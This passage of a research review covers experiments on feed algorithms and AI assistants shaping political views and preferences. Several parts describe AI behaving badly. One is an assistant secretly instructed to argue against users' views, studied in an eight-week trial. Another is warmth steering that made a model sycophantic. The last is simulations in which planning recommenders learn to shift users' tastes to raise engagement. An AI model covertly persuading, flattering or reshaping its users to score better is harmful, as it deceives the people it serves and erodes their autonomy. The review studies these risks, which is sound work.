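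Studies that pay people to leave a platform come closer to ending their exposure to its posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such studies of Facebook. In one, leaving in 2018 reduced polarization. In the other, leaving before the 2020 election reduced net votes for Trump, though the result missed the preset significance threshold. These results fit the idea that some political effects depend on continued exposure to posts. However, leaving a platform also removes much else. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election in which people who deactivated Facebook felt better and knew less about politics.

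### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

A feed can also change behaviour without changing opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real political videos. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four preregistered experiments, the first about gun control and the others about the minimum wage.

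In the first three experiments, the researchers assigned each participant a video to start with. Participants then chose the next video from four recommendations, up to four times. Some people saw balanced recommendations, with two videos on each side of the issue. Others saw slanted recommendations, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other. The researchers manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, and answered questions about the issue a week beforehand and straight afterwards.

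The slant raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Policy attitudes mostly did not change. On an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only reliable effects of the slant were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. A shift of 0.05 would result if one person in five moved one step on every five-point question.

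The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so the null results are informative. But the two sets of recommendations didn't lead to very different viewing. Suppose someone starts with a liberal video and then picks at random. With slanted recommendations, the first choice is liberal 75% of the time. The recommendations then follow whatever that person picked, so the second choice is liberal with probability

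0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

and the third and fourth with probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.53. The average over four choices is 62%, against 50% with balanced recommendations. That 12-point gap amounts to about half a video, and among real liberals the gap was nearer a quarter of one.

Liu and colleagues point out that their participants watched for far longer than people do in most persuasion experiments, where the median exposure in one set of papers was 101 seconds. But only a small part of that viewing differed between the groups, and only that part could have produced an effect. The experiments give good reason to doubt that one session of mildly slanted recommendations polarizes people, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of living in a filter bubble for a year.

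The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on attitudes. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative did modestly affect moderates' attitudes, so the method could detect persuasion. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, which suggests that any change in their attitudes came at least partly from information.

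Liu and colleagues found that YouTube's real recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones, similar to the results of the bot experiments.

### Hiding and adding hostile posts

Some researchers have replaced part of a platform's ranking with their own. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment with 1,256 X users, later published in *Science* (2025). Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their "For you" feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

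The researchers left everyone's feeds unchanged for three days. Over the following week, they moved hostile posts lower in some people's feeds and added extra hostile posts to others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts moved or added per person per day | 85 | 11 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
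| Warmth towards the other party, the day after (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The changes in warmth are small, and both intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). But the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as would be expected if hostile posts were the cause. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have been giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

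The effect doesn't look proportional to the number of posts. Adding 11 hostile posts a day changed people's feelings about as much as demoting 85. Perhaps the first few hostile posts in a day have most of the effect. The added posts also came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics, so they may have had a stronger effect than the ones the algorithm had already picked. The intervals are also wide, so the true effects could differ substantially.

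The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Warmth towards the other party still differed the next day, which makes a passing mood a less likely explanation. The researchers didn't follow people after that.

### Six months on three platforms

If a week of altered ranking changes people's feelings by two degrees, several months might change them by much more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far. Starting shortly before the 2024 election, the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to keep their normal feeds or use one of five alternative algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. One algorithm favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. A third inserted posts from reputable news organizations.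 The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged partisan stereotypes or that both sides were likely to value.

Across all five algorithms, the preregistered index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between participants' thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, as they felt a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own. The two most effective algorithms were the one that also demoted outrage, which lowered the index by 0.042 SD, and the one that added news, which lowered it by 0.044 SD. The researchers found no effects on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

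Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees from the X experiment and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. However, their figure is a change in the gap in warmth between two parties, while the X figure is a change in warmth towards one party. Their experiment was longer but produced a smaller effect, on a measure that should have moved more. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this. Stray and colleagues' extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, and the X experiment excluded anyone whose feed contained little politics. Still, the comparison shows no sign of a small effect that builds up month by month.

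The result is also fragile. Affective polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and the pooled effect only just reached the usual threshold of significance. The estimated effects of all five algorithms were in the same direction, but Stray and colleagues compared them all with the same control group, so the five results are not independent. If that group was slightly more polarized by chance, all five algorithms would seem to reduce polarization more than they did.

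A newer experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds, found little sign that changing what people saw changed their own political views. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, researchers gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans either a feed ranked by engagement, one with a wider range of opinion or a chronological one (Northwestern University, 2026). According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the engagement feed amplified toxic and emotional posts and left people worse at judging political norms, which is a change in their beliefs about other people. Notes on the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, record no detectable change in how extreme participants' own views were, and only a small, non-significant rise in political sectarianism.

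### Why the experiments disagree

| Platform and year | Change to what people saw | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third less from like-minded sources | Election period | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative on issues, none detected on polarization |
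| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Copy of YouTube, 2021–2022 | Slanted recommendations | 23 minutes | Mostly none, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts demoted or added | 7 days | About 2 degrees in warmth towards the other party |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–2025 | Five alternative algorithms | Up to 6 months | 1.5 degrees less polarization |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Engagement, diverse or chronological feed | 8 weeks | None detected |

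The results from Meta's platforms and X seem to conflict largely because only the X experiment also tested turning the algorithm on. That changed opinions, while turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes on any of the platforms. It is unknown whether turning it on would also have changed opinions on Facebook.

The platform matters because algorithms promote different content. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, so persuasion would probably shift users to the right. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally could push individual users in opposite directions and leave the average attitude unchanged. Results can also go out of date because a company can change its algorithm at any time, even during an experiment and without telling the researchers.

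What researchers changed in the feed seems to matter more than how long the change lasted. The YouTube sessions were probably too short and too similar to each other to reveal much, but among the other experiments, effects don't grow with length. A week of altered ranking changed feelings towards the other party at least as much as several months did, and three months without the algorithm did not detectably change attitudes. Switching to chronological order alters many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it increased political content but reduced incivility. Demoting hostile posts changes only the amount of hostile content, which researchers already had reason to think was harmful.

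The outcomes also differ. X's own algorithm changed opinions on issues but had no detected effect on affective polarization, while other researchers changed polarization by rearranging posts. The 2023 experiment could have missed an effect as small as the pooled 0.027 SD found in the six-month experiment, since its published figures imply an interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 SD for its combined measure of partisanship and polarization.

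## Trials of repeated conversation with AI systems

An AI assistant writes its replies for one person and can answer that person's objections, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. Many assistants also keep notes on earlier sessions and use them later. Some can act for their users, for example by shopping. A user may then never see the options the assistant didn't choose, so what they consume could change while their preferences stay the same.

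Researchers have tested conversation itself far more than an assistant's memory or its ability to act for the user. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that talking with an AI model shifted political attitudes more than reading a fixed message written by one. Memory had surprisingly little effect in the trials that varied it. No trial with repeated sessions appears to have tested an assistant that acts on its user's behalf.

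### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a proposal about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. Elite competitive debaters, who had been paid to prepare for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3 points more than the non-political chat.

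Most of the effect seems to have come from information, or what looked like information. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The effects were changes in attitudes to policies, which probably follow from changes in belief.

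Most of the effect later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again. In this group, the effect of the AI conversations fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. In the fourth experiment, talking with an AI model led people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity. When they received another pound about four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable.

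*The Levers of Political Persuasion* gives an earlier point on the curve. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. If attitudes kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month, only 1% would be left after five months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% after 5 to 10. The loss therefore seems to be fast at first and then much slower, although the two studies used different models and the comparison is rough. (Newer models have since replaced all the ones in both studies.)

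Two smaller studies found no decay over two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a single reflective conversation raised people's intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong, by 0.41 SD. The estimated gain was the same 14 days later, though the uncertainty interval is wide enough that about half the gain could have been lost.

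Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for judging acts less harshly if the participant had rated them above the midpoint, and more harshly if the participant had rated them below it. Ratings that began above the midpoint fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the discussion and to 6.81 two weeks later. Those that began below it rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of acts in the control condition barely changed.

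As in Brehm's procedure, though, extreme first ratings tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. The control acts started near the midpoint, at about 5.5, so their ratings would drift less. The apparent strengthening over two weeks could be due to people forgetting their first answers and no longer repeating them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this out, but a control group with equally extreme starting ratings would be more convincing.

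### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Repeated conversations might stop an effect from fading, or build on it. The closest test is an eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

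- For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A control group used the ordinary assistant.
- The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts would have been 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing.

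This is good evidence about what a company could achieve by quietly changing an assistant's instructions, but much weaker evidence about repetition, because participants had so little repeated exposure. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Four in ten participants never encountered it. The others mostly encountered it a handful of times, in passages typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

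The timing also makes the gap look larger than it is. Participants answered minutes after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after the hidden arguments. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who'd had an opening for such an argument within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who'd had one within a week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, but the figures are consistent with the effect of each mention fading quickly.

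Velez and colleagues also looked for a larger effect among people whose earlier conversations suggested that basic income would come up more often, but found none. However, the top third of participants had only about one more persuasive conversation than the bottom third (1.87 against 0.78), and the interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the effect. The result therefore doesn't show what twenty full conversations would do.

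A side experiment gives a better idea of how much of the effect lasts. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which expressed a more positive view of social media to some of them. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD (about 60%) remained three weeks later.

Frequent persuasion may also put people off. The hidden-persuasion group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it (both differences were between 0.11 and 0.13 SD). Votes shifted far more in the simulated voice assistant experiment by Epstein and colleagues, but participants there could not switch to another assistant.

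### Liking and wanting over a month

Companion systems offer regular conversation rather than arguments on a topic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial of repeated sessions. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that better ones have since superseded, to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in a relationship, while the cold ones were formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions.

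Kirk and colleagues asked whether liking and wanting would diverge, as they can in addiction, where people crave something they enjoy less and less. People did come to like the warm versions less. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of that narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions, which is roughly what a mere exposure effect would produce.

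The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, slightly faster with the warm ones. The rise came mostly from the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so it may reflect that coming loss more than a growing craving. People who had used the warm versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Talking about emotional matters rather than politics raised that inclination by 7.5 points.

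Average liking and wanting moved in different directions, at least for the warm versions, but within individuals they usually moved together. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%, while 23% came to like the model less and want it more. Liking fell in 41% of people and wanting rose in 68%, so 28% would have shown that last combination if the two changes were unrelated. Better evidence of an effect comes from the random assignment, because being assigned to a warm version made the combination more common, by about one extra person in every 23.

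The effect of warmth also peaked at a moderate setting. The warmest version was less engaging and produced less attachment than a milder one. Sycophancy may also have contributed to these effects, since the steering that made the model warmer also made it more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic replies raised people's trust in an AI model and their preference for it.

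In a separate study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people talked to the model in just one session. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version were no more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. This suggests that repetition mattered in the month-long study. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, and they surveyed the single-session group a month after its conversation and the repeated-conversation group right after its last one. Recency could therefore explain the difference.

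In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) attribute several changes to repeated exposure on weaker evidence. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a language model for advice about relationships. Their feeling of closeness to the model rose by about 0.15 points a session, from roughly 3.9 to 4.5 on the researchers' scale, and they also found it more useful over time. Giving the model a memory of earlier sessions or a profile of the user did not detectably change either trend. But everyone had five sessions and nobody went without AI, so the increases could also come from the daily topics or from getting used to the questions.

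Familiarity with a chatbot doesn't guarantee liking it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which 118 people talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates today's language models, seven times in three weeks. Over time, the participants found it less attractive and told it less about themselves. They may simply have learned how limited Mitsuku was.

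Effects on loneliness are unsettled. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional or social health from the warm versions. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults suggests that talking to chatbots may leave people lonelier. In a year-long observational study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on one measure. On another measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Loneliness is not a preference, but it can affect choices. Someone who has lost touch with friends may turn to a chatbot because fewer people are available, without liking chatbots any more.

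### Choosing whom to confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, come closest to measuring a preference. In a trial run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human, and they could say yes to both.

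| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

The last row is the most informative because these participants also used ChatGPT every day for a month, yet their preferences hardly changed, so familiarity with the software was not enough to change them. The result fits preference discovery better, since people who confided in ChatGPT found out what that was like, and many liked it more than they had expected.

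As the first column shows, 32% of the personal group would have chosen an AI before the trial began, compared with 20% of the impersonal group. If the groups were of similar size, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. The researchers analysed fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so the kind of person who stayed may have differed between groups. They adjusted for people's initial answers, which helps but can't correct for everything that made people stay. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report on the same trial's social effects, and neither paper shows whether the new preferences lasted after the daily conversations stopped.

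Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that these choices are path-dependent and progressively redirect people away from human connection.

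The figures, however, suggest that in these experiments one conversation with a human changed people's preferences more than one with an AI did. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had already wanted one, so that share rose by only about 2 points. Among those assigned to a human, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups arose because five minutes with a stranger made people more willing to talk to a stranger again. Participants had expected other people to be judgmental and found them less so.

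### Writing assistants and shared judgments

Some AI systems influence what people say before they have decided what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3-era writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a later survey. Teng and colleagues cite newer research in which warning people about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift.

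*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) examined how this happens, using records of 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 writers. Writers read suggestions and decided whether to accept them instead of coming up with ideas. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice any influence.

These experiments measure opinions, which are partly about facts. The suggestions contain arguments, and writers may also persuade themselves by putting those arguments into their own posts, as people seem to do when they write essays against their own views. Writers see the same slant many times in one session, but these experiments don't separate the effect of that repetition from the effect of the arguments.

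*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and showed a slight bias towards sad. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated the bias, and new participants who repeatedly saw the algorithm's answers became more biased. Glickman and Sharot found that this amplification was greater than in interactions between people, partly because of how people perceive AI systems.

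The experiments tested judgments, some of which have right answers. An algorithm's answer is evidence of what the right one might be, so it is reasonable to follow it if the algorithm seems accurate. The experiments show that repeated feedback can train a bias into people, but not that it changes what they want. The algorithm in the faces task was also a simple image classifier, not a conversational assistant.

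In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed doubtful claims with an AI model over four weeks. They became less accurate at judging new claims by themselves, although the conversations were supposed to help. Their skill seems to have declined, which is different from a change in preference or in belief about a particular claim.

### The missing trial

| Trial | Sessions | Main outcomes | What the researchers varied at random |
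|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for 4 weeks | Liking, attachment, intentions | Warmth, topic, memory |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 in 5 days | Closeness, usefulness | Personalization |
| Shi and colleagues | Daily for 28 days | Stated preference for an AI or a human | Topic, and text or voice |
| Velez and colleagues | At least 10 a week for 8 weeks | Attitude to a policy | Hidden persuasion, one open conversation |

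None of these trials randomly varied the number of sessions, and none separated the effect of repetition from the effect of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

Researchers could separate the effect of repetition from that of new arguments by assigning people to 1, 5 or 20 conversations about the same policy, with chats on other subjects added so that everyone spends equal time with the assistant. In half of the groups, the assistant would reword the same few arguments each time, and in the other half it would add new ones. Before the final questions, everyone would read the complete list of arguments, to make their information as equal as possible. If people who had heard the same arguments twenty times still differed from those who had heard them once, repetition would be the likely cause. If more conversations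 changed views further only in the groups with new arguments, people would be responding to the arguments, and perhaps to having had time to think about them.

The timing of the conversations matters as much as their number. Participants should all have their last conversation about the policy on the same day, and the researchers should ask for their views on it again two months after removing the assistant.

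Studies of companion systems need a smaller change. Kirk and colleagues have already run a one-session study and a month-long study with the same model. They would need to randomly assign people to one or the other and question both groups the same number of weeks after their last conversation.

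## Long-run models and whether small effects accumulate

The longest feed experiment so far ran for six months, while many people have used the same platforms for more than a decade. Nobody has randomly assigned people to years of recommendations, so claims about the long run rest on arguments and models. In the best-known argument, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claims in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms have already changed what their users want.

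### Russell's argument and the challenge to it

Russell's reasoning has four premises, though he leaves the third mostly implicit.

1. Platforms typically design their algorithms to maximize clicks.
2. Users who are easier to predict produce more clicks, because the algorithm can feed them items they are likely to click on. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
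3. What an algorithm shows people can change their preferences.
4. The algorithm learns whatever increases its reward. In Russell's words, it "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which here means the user's mind.

If all four are true, the algorithm will learn to make users more predictable, and perhaps more extreme.

The first premise is roughly right. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), most social platforms rank content mainly by a weighted average of predicted engagement rates. The second needs a correction, because predictability has no value to a platform in itself. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one user clicks on half of all sports videos and half of all cooking videos, so the platform can't get more than a 50% click rate. Another clicks on 90% of sports videos and 10% of cooking videos, so the platform can get 90% by showing only sports. A third ignores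 almost everything, which makes them the most predictable of the three but the least valuable. The platform gains from users with strong tastes that are easy to satisfy, and those tastes needn't be political.

Zach Freitas-Groff challenged the argument in a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that current ones do. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable seems hard, so any gain from it should be much smaller than both the noise and the gain from showing people what they already like. Freitas-Groff also pointed out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can make their later clicks easier to predict without changing their preferences, whereas Russell seemed to be claiming that algorithms change what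 people want even when their information stays the same.

The replies offered reasons to worry but no measurement of such a change. One commenter, reallyeli, proposed a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows them more of it. This may radicalize them in a self-reinforcing cycle, but only as a side effect. Another commenter, SamClarke, replied that it doesn't matter whether the algorithm "intends" anything if changing users is a good way to score well in training. Reallyeli then asked whether training would still produce an algorithm that recommends extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks straight away.

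Ozzie Gooen argued that partisan news channels seem to change people, so algorithms that send people to them probably do too. Freitas-Groff answered that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and that the channels might be changing beliefs rather than preferences. Changing someone also takes prolonged exposure, and the clicks gained along the way should affect the algorithm's reward far more than the eventual change in the person.

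A user who becomes more extreme is no better off if the change was accidental, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If Russell is right, algorithms that are better at maximizing long-run clicks should change people more. If reallyeli is right, the direction of change depends on what people already click on, and a more capable algorithm won't necessarily make the change worse.

### The next click and the long run

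Much depends on how far ahead the algorithm looks. One that optimizes the next click picks whichever item has the best immediate prospects. One that plans, usually because engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, picks the item with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Setting γ to 0 gives a next-click system.

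In a hypothetical example, a sports video has a 10% chance of a click and no lasting effect. A political video has an 8% chance, but watching it makes the user 0.01 percentage points more likely to click on each of the next 1,000 items. A system that maximizes only the next click picks the sports video. A system that gives all later clicks equal weight picks the political video, because it adds 0.1 expected later clicks to the initial 0.08, for a total of 0.18.

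First, though, the planner's training has to detect the effect. At a click rate of 10%, the number of clicks on 1,000 items varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9.5. An experiment would need roughly 140,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 clicks. So Freitas-Groff's point about noise is persuasive for a small service, but less so for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. (Learning such an effect separately for every video would still be very hard.)

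Facebook has experimented with using reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, according to Flodorner, a commenter on Freitas-Groff's post. The method can plan at least a few steps ahead, but it was unclear whether one that optimized only for the next click would have done just as well.

Next-click training may not keep a system short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions that Russell's fourth premise does not separate. An incentive to change users is *present* if changing them would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn to change them given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does change them.

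To test when an incentive is revealed, the researchers had software play a game against its own past choices. Cooperating lowered the current round's score by half a point and raised the next round's by one point. Software trained only on the current round's reward should therefore never cooperate, and with the basic training method it almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often took over, even though each copy still trained only on the current round, because copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when the outer loop compared scores.

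A company does something similar by hand if it runs several versions of a recommender for two months and keeps the one with the most engagement. Each version may be optimised only for the next click, but the company's selection favours any version that happens to change users in ways that raise engagement. This seems to me the most plausible way for today's systems to bear out Russell's conclusion, though Krueger and colleagues did not test it on a real platform.

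Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. With the outer loop, predictions improved faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. This narrowing of the audience doesn't require anyone's preferences to change, because a site can make its audience more predictable by losing the people it predicts badly. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulation. They found that the outer loop can increase it, but it did so only for recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate.

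Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues simulated a recommender that plans ahead in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users drifted towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from economic theory. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes.

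| Recommender | Engagement, given users' tastes at the time | Value of the same choices, judged by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Next-click | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Planning, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The planner gained 31% more engagement than the next-click system by shifting users' tastes toward ones that were easier to satisfy. What users chose after the shift had no value when judged by their original tastes. The next-click system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

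These simulations support Russell's fourth premise for systems that plan, but they assume the second and third. Carroll and colleagues write that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting has this property. They also write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice has yet to be measured. Russell's book had treated that influence as established three years earlier.

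### Four ways to model the change

The simplest models move a person's opinion towards whatever the recommender shows. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, build on a version that, for one person without social contacts, amounts to

x(t+1) = h·x(0) + m·x(t) + r·u

where x(t) is the person's opinion at step t, on a scale from −1 to 1, and u is the position of the recommended content. The weights h, m and r add up to 1. They represent the pull of the original opinion, the carry-over from the latest one and the influence of the content. If the content never changes, the person ends up a fraction r/(1 − m) of the way towards it.

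In one of their simulations, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, a person who clicks on everything moves halfway to the recommended position after one step and eventually 62.5% of the way. No experiment has found a shift nearly that large from a single video, although the model doesn't specify how long a step lasts.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh add a user who resists influence. Whenever this user's opinion is more than a set distance from where it started (0.2 in the same simulation), their probability of clicking falls by a factor of 1.2. If the content is far enough from the original opinion, the probability eventually falls to zero. A user without social contacts then returns to their original opinion. A user whose friends keep clicking may still drift, because the friends pass on the influence.

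People can resist in this way only if they notice that they are drifting, and the writers Bhat interviewed about their AI writing assistants noticed no influence. Another limitation is that the probability of clicking in the model can fall but never rise again, so a user who resists eventually abandons recommendations altogether, whereas real users can unfollow one account and carry on.

In the preference-discovery model of Della Lena and colleagues, true tastes stay fixed and only people's estimates of them change. This makes accumulation work very differently. If a listener hears n artists separately and equally often, the expected squared error of their estimates, added up over all the artists, is

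σ²n²/t

where t is the total number of listens and σ² is the variance of the noise in each experience. With ten artists and 1,000 listens, the typical error for each artist is 0.1σ. Halving it takes another 3,000 listens. Most of the change in behaviour therefore comes early, and further exposure brings people closer to their own tastes.

That holds only if exposure is varied. Della Lena and colleagues prove that repeating the most common combinations from a person's past slows learning more than any other approach open to a provider who doesn't know the person's tastes. The starting values in one of their simulations show why. A consumer expects utility of 0.9 from one good and 1.2 from another, when both are really worth 1. If the two always come together in equal amounts, the consumer expects 2.1 and gets 2. If the consumer attributes the shortfall equally to both goods, the estimates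 become 0.85 and 1.15. These add up to the correct total, so repeating the combination will not correct them, even though the consumer now underrates the first good more than before.

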